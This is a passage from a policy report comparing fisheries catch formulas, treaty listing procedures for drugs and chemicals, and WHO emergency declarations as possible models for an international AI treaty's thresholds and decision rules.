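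The simulations let governments choose a formula without first agreeing on which model of the stock is right. A formula that works only under one optimistic model will fail under many of the other 47.

For each area, the formula uses five series of measurements, such as counts of larvae or the number of fish caught for a given effort. Scientists scale each series so that 1 is its average in a reference period, combine them into a weighted average, and take the mean of the last three years. If this index is 1 or more, the limit is proportional to it:

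limit = base catch × multiplier × index

When the index is below 1, the rule squares it, so that fleets take a smaller share of a scarcer stock. The rule then slows changes to the catch limit in two steps. It first takes the square root of the ratio between the new result and the old limit, then caps any rise at 20% and any fall at 35%. It ignores changes of less than 50 tonnes in the west or 1,000 tonnes in the east.

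Suppose a stock has a limit of 1,000 tonnes and the base catch times the multiplier is also 1,000. The table shows the next limit for four readings of the index.

| Index | Result of the formula | After the square root | New limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.69 | 1,690 tonnes | 1,300 tonnes | 1,200 tonnes |
| 1.00 | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 0.80 | 640 tonnes | 800 tonnes | 800 tonnes |
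| 0.50 | 250 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 650 tonnes |

The last row shows the drawback of keeping catch limits stable. The stock has halved and the formula alone would allow 250 tonnes, but fleets may take 650 tonnes a year for three years. If the index stays at 0.5, the next run lowers the limit only to about 423 tonnes, for another three years. The simulations included the brakes on change, so the scientists judged this delay tolerable for a fish that lives for decades. The same brakes might be reckless for a danger that develops faster.

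### The first time the bluefin formula called for a cut

In its first run, for 2023 to 2025, the procedure raised the eastern limit and left the western one at 2,726 tonnes. The second run, in 2025, was harder because the formula produced a cut of about 6% in the west, to 2,568 tonnes, along with another large rise in the east.

Meanwhile, scientists had new evidence about the western stock. They could estimate how many adults were alive from how often genetic samples came from close relatives, since such matches are rarer in a larger population. The results suggested that the stock was healthier than assumed in the simulations. The middle estimate for 2016 rose from about 70% of the target level to about 100%.

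Under the procedure, this mattered only if it amounted to exceptional circumstances, and the scientists could not agree whether it did. The new estimates lay within the range the simulations had covered, but their distribution differed enough to affect the formula. The scientists therefore gave governments two sets of figures, one from the adopted formula and one from a version retuned to the genetic evidence.

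| Area | Adopted formula | Retuned formula | Limit set for 2026–2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East | 48,403 tonnes | 45,191 tonnes | 48,403 tonnes |
| West | 2,568 tonnes | 2,963 tonnes | 3,081.6 tonnes |

Governments adopted the higher figure in the east and exceeded both figures in the west, where they set the limit at exactly 120% of the formula's result. The rules on exceptional circumstances allow the total catch to reach 120% of that result before the overshoot counts as exceptional. The preamble of the western plan by ICCAT (2025) shows that governments used this margin for overshooting to justify a higher limit.

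The higher limit gave every quota holder a larger quota. Under the sharing table in the same plan, a western limit of 2,568 tonnes would have given the United States 1,303 tonnes, Canada 539 and Japan 581. The higher limit gave them about 1,510, 624 and 762. The shares were negotiated as part of the deal, so governments might have divided a smaller total differently, but none of the three had an obvious reason to insist on the formula.

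The departure was small. The western limit is 4% above the retuned figure, which reflected the best new evidence, whereas the limit for 2007 was almost double the advice. But governments that wanted to rely on that evidence in the west should also have accepted the lower figure in the east. ICCAT (2025) nevertheless described both limits in its press release as "based on the current management procedure".

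In January 2026 the United States told ICCAT that it would report its recreational catch of western bluefin but no longer count it against its quota. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026) contains the replies. Japan put the American recreational catch at 451 tonnes in 2024. Canada argued that the simulations had assumed a limit on catches from every source, and that leaving some out would invalidate the tests. The European Union replied that ICCAT had already "stretched the scientific advice to the maximum" and that any catch above the new limit would count as exceptional circumstances. ICCAT's secretariat and the chair of the bluefin panel also read the rules differently from the United States, but noted that they had no authority to interpret them. A formula can therefore set a catch limit without giving anyone the authority to decide which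 fish count towards it.

### Formulas tend to arrive after the cuts

Southern bluefin tuna has a longer record under a pre-agreed catch rule. Its commission, CCSBT, adopted a management procedure in 2011, when the breeding stock was at about 5% of its original size, aiming for a 70% chance of reaching 20% by 2035. Scientists now estimate the stock at 28%, with a range of 21% to 37%, and expect it to reach 30%, a higher target set later, by 2028, seven years early. The catch limit has risen from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 23,647 for 2027–2029. When governments set the latest limit, they noted that their scientists considered an unusually high catch rate in 2025 to be an exceptional circumstance, so good surprises can also trigger the check.

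The procedure was not the only cause of this recovery. A 2006 review found evidence in Japanese market data that Japan had exceeded its quota for years, and Japan accepted a cut of about half to that quota. In 2009 governments lowered the total catch limit by a further 20%. They reached both decisions through ordinary negotiation. In the eastern Atlantic, governments also made cuts in 2009 and 2010, more than a decade before they adopted the formula.

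Pacific bluefin fits the same pattern. De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*, reports that the stock had fallen to 2.6% of its historic size before a rebuilding plan brought it back. In September 2026, after ten years of research and mediation, the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission adopted a harvest strategy that allows slightly higher catches now and reduces them automatically if the stock declines. At the same meeting, the commission could not agree on a similar arrangement for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack. Minutes published by WCPFC, the commission for the western and central Pacific, show that negotiators also temporarily raised the limit on changes for 2027 and 2028. An observer from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a conservation funder, urged them to avoid further ad hoc changes and to respect any future cuts.

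States seem more willing to bind themselves to a formula when they expect its first results to be favorable. Such a formula could still be useful if it binds them when later results are unfavorable, but the bluefin records offer little evidence on whether it would. The southern bluefin procedure has not yet required a cut. When the Atlantic bluefin procedure required a small cut in the west, governments raised the limit instead.

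A formula that sets the total catch also leaves governments to bargain over their shares. Europêche, an association of European fishing companies, complained that the 2025 ICCAT meeting had concentrated almost entirely on bluefin and its allocation, leaving other business undone. That business included yellowfin. Governments have agreed on a total catch for yellowfin but not on how to divide it, so no fleet is clearly responsible when the total is exceeded. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that catches have exceeded the total for twelve years and that the November 2026 meeting again ended without an agreement on shares.

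### When one state can block

When decisions require consensus, any member can delay them. At ICCAT, supporters of a stronger ban on shark finning spent eighteen years trying to require vessels to land sharks with their fins attached. Shark League's *Atlantic Tuna Commission Takes Inadequate Wait-and-See Approach to Shark Conservation* (2026) reports that the effort ended that year in a complicated compromise led by Japan, which had repeatedly blocked consensus.

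When a member blocks a new rule, the effect depends on what happens to the old one. The Antarctic fisheries body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), makes all its substantive decisions by consensus. In 2021 Russia refused to accept a catch limit for Patagonian toothfish around South Georgia, which Britain administers and Argentina claims. Russia argued that the fishery was harming the stock, but other members saw no scientific basis for its position. The previous limit had expired, so there was no agreed limit.

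Britain then licensed vessels for the 2022 season under its own limit. The United States held that nobody could lawfully fish there without a limit from CCAMLR, and refused to allow imports of the catch. Russia had said it was blocking a limit to protect the fish, but fishing went ahead under rules that other members disputed.

Catches of krill, a small crustacean that whales, seals and penguins eat, had two limits. One capped the total catch in the south-west Atlantic sector at 620,000 tonnes a season and had no expiry date. The other, which needed renewal, divided this total among smaller areas so that fleets would not take too much from the feeding grounds near the Antarctic Peninsula. Members failed to renew it in 2024. The following season, fleets concentrated their fishing, reached the overall cap for the first time and had to stop in early August 2025, months before the season's scheduled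 end. At their meeting that October, governments still could not agree to restore the division.

The overall cap stayed in force without a new decision when members deadlocked, but the toothfish limit and the division of the krill catch lapsed. The members, their interests and the voting rule were the same in all three cases. If an AI treaty's compute threshold lapsed every year, a blocking state would have the same power that Russia had over toothfish. That state would gain nothing by waiting if the threshold lasted until the parties replaced it, unless it wanted the threshold changed.

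### Objections that need reasons

Members of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, which manages jack mackerel and other species on the high seas, can adopt a measure by a three-quarters majority if consensus fails. This removes the single-state veto, though it may give states a reason to recruit friendly members, as they did in the whaling commission. A state that loses the vote can object, but only on the ground that the measure unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the organisation's convention or the law of the sea. It must also propose an alternative with an equivalent effect. A small review panel then examines the objection within weeks.

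Russia used this procedure in 2013, after a jack mackerel decision gave it no share of the catch. The panel agreed that the decision discriminated against Russia but rejected Russia's proposed alternative. It recommended instead that Russia catch only what others left uncaught within the overall limit. Ecuador objected to its share in 2018, and the panel in that case found no unjustified discrimination.

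The two cases show that the rule lets a country contest unfair treatment without escaping the catch limit. Russia won its argument about discrimination but gained no right to push the total catch above what the scientists had advised. Under ICCAT's rules, by contrast, Libya could leave the 2007 plan without having to convince anyone that it had been treated unfairly. Two cases are too few to show that the rule makes objections rarer.

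### What politics moved to an earlier stage

Once governments had adopted the Atlantic bluefin formula, they had much less to argue about in the east. In 2025 they adopted the formula's result to the tonne, rather than negotiating a figure between the old limit and the largest increase the procedure allows. Fleets can now predict future limits more easily, and scientists no longer face pressure to produce a convenient estimate just before a meeting.

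Some of the pressure shifts to the design of the formula, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. The 60% objective, for example, allows up to a 40% chance that a stock will end the period depleted or overfished. Biology does not determine that number. Governments also decided to assess the risk of collapse only over years 11 to 30 of the simulations, to give the procedure time to rebuild stocks that were depleted at the start in some models. For the first round, they limited any cut to 10% instead of 35%.

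The multipliers are another example. The eastern one rises each year until 2027 and the western one falls until 2030. Even if the measurements never changed, the formula's result would be about two-thirds higher in the east by 2027, before the brakes are applied, and more than a quarter lower in the west by 2030. So the western cut of 2025 happened partly because the multiplier fell, a decline governments had accepted in 2022.

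Even the weights scientists give to measurements reflect preferences about catches. According to ICCAT's technical annex, scientists tripled the weights of three western data series, from American, Japanese and Canadian fisheries, to avoid a steep drop in the typical western catch limit during the 2030s. This raised the three series' combined weight from about half of the western index to more than three-quarters. There is no sign that anyone manipulated the data, and smoother limits were one of the stated objectives. But the change affects how many tonnes three governments can share out, and few outsiders would find it in an annex of equations.

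Even so, settling the politics earlier has advantages. In 2022 nobody knew exactly which limit the formula would produce in 2028, so governments had to consider how the formula would perform in general as well as their next quota. They could also see the likely effect of each choice on the stock and on catches, which is rarely possible when they negotiate a catch limit directly. Settling the politics early helps less when governments can reopen the formula once they know its result. The 2025 plan requires them to set the western limits for 2029–2031 "strictly in accordance with the application of the MP" (the management procedure), but the same sentence allows them to revise the procedure in 2028, the year they will set those limits.

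## How are drugs and dangerous chemicals added to treaty lists?

Experts compare a new substance with written criteria, and if governments accept the result, duties already set out in the treaty apply to it. A substance is either on the list or off it, whereas governments can set a fishing catch limit slightly above the scientific advice. Listing is therefore closer than fisheries management to the decision an AI treaty would need, which is whether a particular system has crossed a threshold.

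Four treaty regimes list drugs or dangerous chemicals with input from experts. The UN drug conventions control narcotics and other psychoactive drugs. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists nerve agents and similar poisons for declaration and inspection. The Stockholm Convention eliminates or restricts pollutants that last for years and travel long distances, and the Rotterdam Convention helps countries refuse imports of hazardous chemicals. The experts do broadly similar work in all four regimes, but governments have very different ways of rejecting their conclusions.

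### How a new opioid comes under control

Laboratories first reported N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene in 2023. It is one of the nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, and in animal tests it was more potent than fentanyl. It came under worldwide control through the procedure in the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975):

1. A state or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN Secretary-General that a substance may need control.
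2. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of independent specialists, reviews the evidence. It considered this opioid in October 2025.
3. WHO sends its finding and a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states.
4. The Commission votes. A transcript from the United Nations (2026) shows that in March 2026 it accepted the recommendation by 48 votes to none, with Qatar abstaining.
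5. The Secretary-General informs all governments, and the controls bind each party on the day it receives the notice. In this case the notice went out on 29 May 2026.

The experts' meeting therefore led to a legal duty in about seven months. A substance can take much longer to reach the experts. The Commission also voted that day to control MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid that laboratories had first reported in 2015. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) reports that detections rose from 5 in 2023 to 18 in 2024. Part of the delay was therefore probably a wait for evidence of harm. A speaker in CND Blog's *CND intersessional session 5 legal, scientific and regulatory challenges in scheduling substances* (2024) complained that listing often takes months or years and that data on use and harm are lacking.

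The controls on MDMB-FUBINACA did not take effect until 25 November 2026 because it falls under a different treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), which has considerably different rules.

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What WHO must find | Abuse and harm similar to those of a listed drug, or convertibility into one | Dependence and effects on the mind, or similarity to a listed drug, plus evidence of a present or likely public health and social problem |
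| Majority needed | More than half of the members voting | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| When the duty starts | On receipt of the notice | 180 days after the notice |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, with reasons |

Under the 1971 treaty, an absent member has the same effect as one that votes no.

The 1971 treaty makes WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". The Commission may still weigh economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors, and it can place a drug on a different schedule (a list with its own level of control) from the one WHO recommended. The 1961 treaty does not call WHO's assessments determinative, but it allows the Commission to act only in accordance with WHO's recommendation. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) argues that the Commission should accept WHO's science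 under both treaties. It adds that neither treaty explains what counts as a good social or administrative reason for refusing a recommendation.

The partial opt-out in the 1971 treaty is much narrower than the right to object in the tuna commission. A state must explain within the 180 days why exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, and it must still apply a minimum set, including licences for manufacture and trade. If an opt-out seriously endangers the treaty's aims, the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, can recommend that other countries stop trading particular drugs with that state. Under either treaty, a party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to reverse a listing, but the controls stay in force during the review.

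### Governments accept new controls more readily than looser ones

Governments nearly always agree when WHO recommends controlling a new drug. They accepted the recommendations that reached them on all twelve substances in March 2020 (WHO, 2020), all six in March 2025 (WHO, 2025), and all three in March 2026. Nineteen of these 21 substances were new drugs rather than medicines, so few lawful producers or patients stood to lose.

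The 2026 votes were nearly unanimous, though the session was otherwise divided. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report by a network of groups seeking drug policy reform, describes the end of the "Vienna consensus", the Commission's custom of avoiding votes. The American delegate mocked other countries' speeches as platitudes during the debate on listing, but the United States and China voted for all three controls.

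Cannabis was different. WHO sent the Commission eight recommendations in January 2019, most of which would have loosened or rearranged existing controls. According to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), governments followed only one. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021) recorded these results from its meeting of 2 December 2020:

| WHO proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
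| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty | 27 | 25 | 1 | Accepted |
| Add dronabinol, a form of THC, to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Remove cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Exempt cannabidiol products with at most 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
| Put certain THC medicines on the lightest schedule | – | – | – | Rejected by consensus |

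(THC is the main intoxicating compound in cannabis.) The other three recommendations depended on the dronabinol proposal and lapsed when it failed.

Schedule IV is for especially harmful drugs whose medical benefits do not make up for the danger. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so the successful vote recognised its medical value but left most of the duties in place. If one supporting state had voted against the proposal, the vote would have tied and the proposal would have failed. It would have fallen nine votes short of the majority required under the 1971 treaty.

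The Commission already had a long history with dronabinol, which doctors use to treat nausea in cancer and HIV patients. WHO had recommended lighter controls on the drug under the 1971 treaty. According to Hallam and colleagues, who wrote for two organisations critical of strict drug prohibition, the United States argued in 2007 that the medical evidence was too weak and suggested agreeing by consensus not to vote. The chair accepted after seeing "a lot of nodding" in the room. In 2014 the Netherlands obtained a vote, but only nine states supported the change. Several governments praised the expert committee and then criticised its data, although the treaty makes WHO's scientific findings determinative. That clause did not stop them, because governments can vote no without having to defend their reasons.

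WHO's advice has more legal force when WHO recommends against a new control. In 2006 and 2012 its experts advised against listing ketamine, which is often the only anaesthetic available in poor countries. They held that the Commission could not impose international controls without a WHO recommendation. The Commission instead passed resolutions encouraging countries to control ketamine themselves, and the International Narcotics Control Board repeatedly urged the same. Many countries did, and Hallam and colleagues argue that the Commission and the Board had thereby created a parallel system of control that bypassed the scientific review.

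### What the coca leaf review decided

The treaties' criteria can also matter more than the evidence about harm. In 2025 WHO's committee completed its first review of coca leaf in more than thirty years. It acknowledged that chewing the leaf and drinking coca tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks, but still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I because manufacturers can easily and profitably turn it into cocaine (WHO, 2026). Since WHO proposed no change, the Commission had no coca leaf proposal to vote on in March 2026.

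The Transnational Institute, which campaigns for drug policy reform, disputes this use of the convertibility test in *Coca review denouement*. It argues that the test was meant for chemicals whose molecules can be transformed into a drug. Cocaine is already present in the leaf, and a manufacturer only has to extract it with solvents. The institute also argues that other articles of the treaties would still restrict coca growing and cocaine production if the leaf came off the list. By its rough estimate, a trafficker would need 700,000 coca tea bags to make a kilogram of cocaine, at a cost far above the European wholesale price.

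The tea-bag calculation is persuasive about retail products but less so about bulk shipments of leaf. The main disagreement is over the meaning of "convertible", and more research on coca's effects could not settle it. An AI treaty would face a similar problem if it covered models that developers could adapt into dangerous ones. Experts might agree on how a model behaves today but disagree on how much retraining would count as making a different model.

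### Chemical weapons: approval unless someone objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it harder for governments to leave a proposal undecided. Any party can propose adding a substance to its schedules. The written criteria for Schedule 1, the strictest, include whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, how toxic it is, and whether it has significant peaceful uses. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) assesses the proposal within 60 days, and the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states then has 90 days to make a recommendation.

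If the council recommends the change, it counts as approved unless a party objects within another 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The nuclear test-ban treaty has almost the same rule for default adoption, but governments have actually used this one. A single objection can delay a change but not block it, and once the change enters into force, it binds every party.

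The only test so far followed the March 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed that the poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. Sanders-Zakre (2019) reports that the Executive Council agreed to the proposal on 14 January 2019, but Russia dissociated itself from the decision. Russia then objected within the 90 days, so a decision on the proposal had to wait until the conference in November.

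Russia had also made a proposal. OPCW staff found that one of the proposal's five groups of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the final version left that group out. Russia dropped its opposition once other states accepted the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, adding five families of compounds by Chemistry World's count. These were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997. They became binding on 7 June 2020, which OPCW (2019) calculated from the date of notification.

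The process took about twenty months. Without Russia's objection, the three countries' proposal would probably have taken effect around October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. The possibility of a two-thirds vote may have encouraged Russia to settle, but Russia also got most of what it had proposed, and it's unclear from one case which mattered more. The Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the start of the new duty, so the date looks less certain in Canada.

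Adding the chemicals did not resolve the dispute over who had used them. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the agreement to add them dealt with the treaty's deeper compliance problems or merely masked them. A procedure for changing a list can work while some parties suspect others of breaking the treaty, but it does not remove the suspicion.

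### The Stockholm Convention: numerical tests and a vote

The Stockholm Convention has the most precise written criteria of the four regimes. A party proposes a chemical, and a review committee of 31 specialists nominated by governments checks it against a set of tests:

- **Persistence:** it takes more than two months for half of the chemical to break down in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment.
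- **Accumulation:** its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water.
- **Long-range travel:** its half-life in air is more than two days, or monitoring finds it far from where anyone released it.
- **Harm:** there is evidence that it can damage human health or the environment.

The committee can accept other evidence of persistence and accumulation when these measurements are missing or incomplete. Experts therefore use the numbers as a guide, whereas a fisheries formula produces an answer by itself.

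If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile, in which it must judge whether the chemical's long-range travel is likely to cause harm serious enough to justify global action. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop a proposal at this stage. The committee then studies substitutes, costs and possible controls, and recommends whether to list the chemical. If its members cannot agree, it can take each of these steps by a two-thirds vote. Deciding whether the harm justifies global action requires the committee to judge acceptable risk as well as chemistry, although governments make the final decision.

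At the conference of the parties, governments first seek consensus. If they fail, a three-quarters majority of those voting can add the chemical. The listing takes effect one year after the United Nations notifies the parties, and a state can opt out during that year. When joining the treaty, a state could instead choose to be bound only by the new listings it accepts. Australia, China and India chose this opt-in arrangement, which is why they could accept such different numbers of the later additions.

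Governments first voted on a listing in May 2015, after India opposed the committee's recommendation to act on pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. The parties approved the listing by more than ninety votes to two, with an exemption for utility poles. The vote let the other parties go ahead without India's agreement, but India had no duty to stop using the chemical because new listings bind it only if it opts in.

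Most listings still pass by consensus. In 2025 the parties added the insecticide chlorpyrifos, a group of industrial chemicals called medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, and a group of long-lasting fluorinated acids. States had proposed all three in 2021, so adoption took about four years, and the listings took more than another year to become binding. Governments also attached exemptions, including several for continued agricultural uses of chlorpyrifos. A state that expects to lose a vote can still obtain exemptions by joining the consensus.

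### The Rotterdam Convention: one objection is enough

Listing under the Rotterdam Convention imposes a much lighter duty. Each party must tell the others whether it will allow imports of the chemical, and exporting countries must make their companies follow those decisions. The listing itself does not ban the chemical. For most chemicals, the process begins when countries in at least two regions of the world report that they have banned or severely restricted the substance for health or environmental reasons. A review committee checks whether those decisions were based on a proper risk evaluation and recommends whether to list the chemical. The conference of the parties can add it only by consensus, and the listing then binds every party, with no opt-out.

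Chrysotile, or white asbestos, accounts for nearly all the asbestos still sold. The committee concluded that it met the criteria, and governments first considered listing it in 2006. A few states, most of them producers or users, have blocked the listing ever since. Canada was a leading opponent until its asbestos industry collapsed, and Russia and Kazakhstan, which still mine chrysotile, continue to oppose listing it. The other five commercial forms of asbestos are already on the list, so chrysotile's exclusion reflects trade more than evidence about cancer. At the 2025 conference, governments listed two pesticides but again did not list chrysotile.

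Several governments have tried to change the consensus rule. In 2017 a group of African countries proposed allowing a three-quarters vote when consensus fails. Switzerland, Mali and Australia later proposed a separate annex for chemicals that met the criteria but could not get consensus. Importing countries would have had to give explicit consent for these chemicals. The parties have adopted neither proposal. A three-quarters majority could amend the treaty's main text, but the amendment would bind only states that ratified it, so the blocking states could stay under the old rule.

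The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions are almost a natural experiment in voting versus vetoes, because they have largely the same members, government-nominated review committees of the same size, and conferences held together every two years. India's objection did not keep pentachlorophenol off the Stockholm list, while a handful of objections have kept chrysotile off the Rotterdam list for twenty years. This is good evidence that a veto can block an expert recommendation that would probably pass under a voting rule.

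But the two cases differ in more than the voting rule. Chrysotile has exporters with a large market to defend, whereas pentachlorophenol was already in decline in many countries. Stockholm also offers exemptions and opt-outs, which make losing a vote easier to accept. The insecticide endosulfan is a better comparison because both treaties considered it. India helped block it under Rotterdam in 2008. Meanwhile, the Stockholm committee moved it through review by voting, over objections from its Indian member, and in April 2011 the parties agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions. Two months later, Rotterdam's parties listed it as well. Once countries had agreed to phase out endosulfan, they had little reason to block a duty to respect other countries' import decisions.

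Listings are easier to adopt under the Stockholm Convention than under the Rotterdam Convention, but Stockholm lets states opt out of them, while Rotterdam's bind every party. Giving Rotterdam a three-quarters vote without an opt-out would go further than copying Stockholm, because the majority could bind states that voted against a listing. The 1961 drug convention, the chemical weapons treaty and the ozone adjustments already allow this. An AI agreement modelled on Stockholm would be less useful if the state building the most capable systems opted out.

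### What happens when producers change the molecule

Listing a substance encourages people to make similar ones that aren't listed. A chemist can alter a controlled opioid slightly and sell the result while governments start a new review. CND Blog records an official telling the Commission that it had controlled 78 new psychoactive substances since 2014, but that many more had appeared. After the Commission listed two nitazenes in March 2026, another nitazene, etomethazene, and two opioids from a different family were on the agenda for the October expert meeting, according to WHO's *49th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents*.

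One option is to list a whole class of chemicals at once. At the March session, China's delegate told the Commission that his country already controlled nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids by category. But the UN drug treaties refer to WHO assessing "a substance", which favours individual reviews. The chemical weapons schedules define many entries by a common molecular structure with variable parts, so one entry can cover compounds that nobody has yet made. The 2025 Stockholm listing of fluorinated acids also covers a range of molecules and their related compounds.

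Listing a whole class of chemicals reduces missed triggers but increases false triggers, because experts have not tested every member for harm and some may turn out to be useful medicines. A class listing can also leave gaps. In August 2020, two months after the Novichok additions took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The poison appears to have been a Novichok from a branch of the family that the new entries did not cover.

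Governments can also impose controls before WHO finishes its assessment. The 1961 treaty lets the Commission order all parties to apply its Schedule I controls to a drug while WHO reviews it. The Commission considered this in 1981 for the painkiller pentazocine but decided against it. The 1971 treaty only requires parties to consider provisional controls, and Britain invoked that provision for the stimulant mephedrone in 2014. Hallam and colleagues warn that such controls bypass scientific review and could restrict useful medicines. The risk is greater because provisional controls under the 1961 treaty have no expiry date, unlike the emergency limits in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues.

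Under a law New Zealand passed in July 2013, manufacturers had to prove that a new psychoactive product was low-risk before selling it, so officials no longer needed to identify each variant in advance. The government changed its approach within a year. That was too soon to tell whether the law could work, but the episode showed that shifting the burden of proof does not remove the political pressure around individual products.

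The Chemical Weapons Convention depends less than the other regimes on keeping its list complete, because it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. Using a Novichok in Salisbury in 2018 was therefore already illegal. Adding it to Schedule 1 brought strict limits on production and new duties to declare facilities and admit inspectors. When a new variant falls outside the list, inspectors lose a routine way to find it.

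An AI treaty could likewise combine a general ban on certain dangerous activities with a list that determines which developers must report to inspectors. But the chemical weapons ban depends on what someone intends to do with a poison, and a developer can build an AI system that causes serious harm without intending any. An AI treaty's general ban would therefore have to define the danger by something other than intent.

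## What follows when the World Health Organization declares an emergency?

Even the fastest listing procedures take months, which is too slow for an epidemic. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, therefore let WHO's Director-General, whom member governments elect, declare an international emergency within days. No government has to approve the declaration and none can veto it, but governments remain largely free to decide how to respond.

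### Who raises the alarm

The formal name for the alarm is a public health emergency of international concern. Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), an event must meet three conditions. It must be extraordinary, it must endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and it must potentially require a coordinated international response. These conditions contain no numbers, unlike the tests for pollutants under the Stockholm Convention. The procedure has five steps:

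1. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory as a possible emergency. It answers four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. Two yes answers are enough.
2. WHO can also act on reports from other sources. The government concerned then has 24 hours to reply with the information it has.
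3. The Director-General consults that government. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the process continues without its consent.
4. An Emergency Committee of specialists, whom the Director-General selects mainly from a standing roster, advises on whether the event qualifies and what WHO should recommend. An affected state can nominate a member and present its case, but it cannot postpone the meeting.
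5. The Director-General makes the final decision.

WHO first used the procedure for the 2009 influenza pandemic, and its use later led to a dispute over experts' links with drug companies. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, the first committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it.

### What the declaration changes

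After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or tracing contacts, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". Most of the legal effects fall on WHO itself. It may share information it previously had to keep from other governments, and it must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and tests. States must help one another and support WHO's response, but the amendments in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) make this duty "subject to applicable law and available resources".

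The firmer duties apply whether or not WHO has declared an emergency. States must report events, answer WHO's questions and maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks. A state may adopt stricter measures than WHO recommends, but it is legally bound to base them on scientific principles and the available evidence, and to restrict travel no more than reasonable alternatives would. If it turns travellers away or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must generally give WHO its reasons within 48 hours of starting, and review the measure within three months.

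WHO can ask a state to reconsider but cannot punish it. Another state can demand consultations, but arbitration requires both states to have accepted it.

Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they are not supposed to continue beyond the second annual meeting of WHO's members after the declaration. The polio recommendations have continued past the second limit. WHO declared an emergency over the spread of poliovirus in May 2014, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* shows that the Director-General was still extending recommendations after the committee's 45th meeting in May 2026.

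### Five declarations

The table compares five declarations. The delay runs from the first official report of the outbreak, and the case numbers are those known at the time.

| Emergency | Declared | Delay | Known cases | Committee's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 4½ months | About 1,700 | In favour |
| Ebola, Congo | 17 July 2019 | 11½ months | About 2,500 | In favour, after advising against it three times |
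| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 1 month | About 7,800 | In favour, after splitting a week earlier |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 weeks | More than 16,000 | Nine against, six in favour |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | In favour, two days after the declaration |

The delay in 2014 came before any committee met on Ebola, because the Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not convene one until August. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* describes how, earlier that year, a committee assessed polio in April and WHO declared an emergency over it in May. By then Ebola had already crossed from Guinea into Liberia. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that senior officials discussed an Ebola declaration in June but feared it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies.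 The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

In the next large Ebola outbreak, in eastern Congo, the committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and advised against a declaration each time. By the June meeting, the virus had already spread to Uganda. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that a declaration would bring no benefit and could do considerable harm, because other countries might restrict travel and trade. The usefulness of a declaration is not one of the three conditions. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

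On 22 and 23 January 2020, the committee on the new coronavirus divided almost evenly, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. There were then fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. A week later there were thirteen times as many, and the virus was spreading between people in several other countries. Jee (2020), one of the committee's 15 members, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the eventual declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems.

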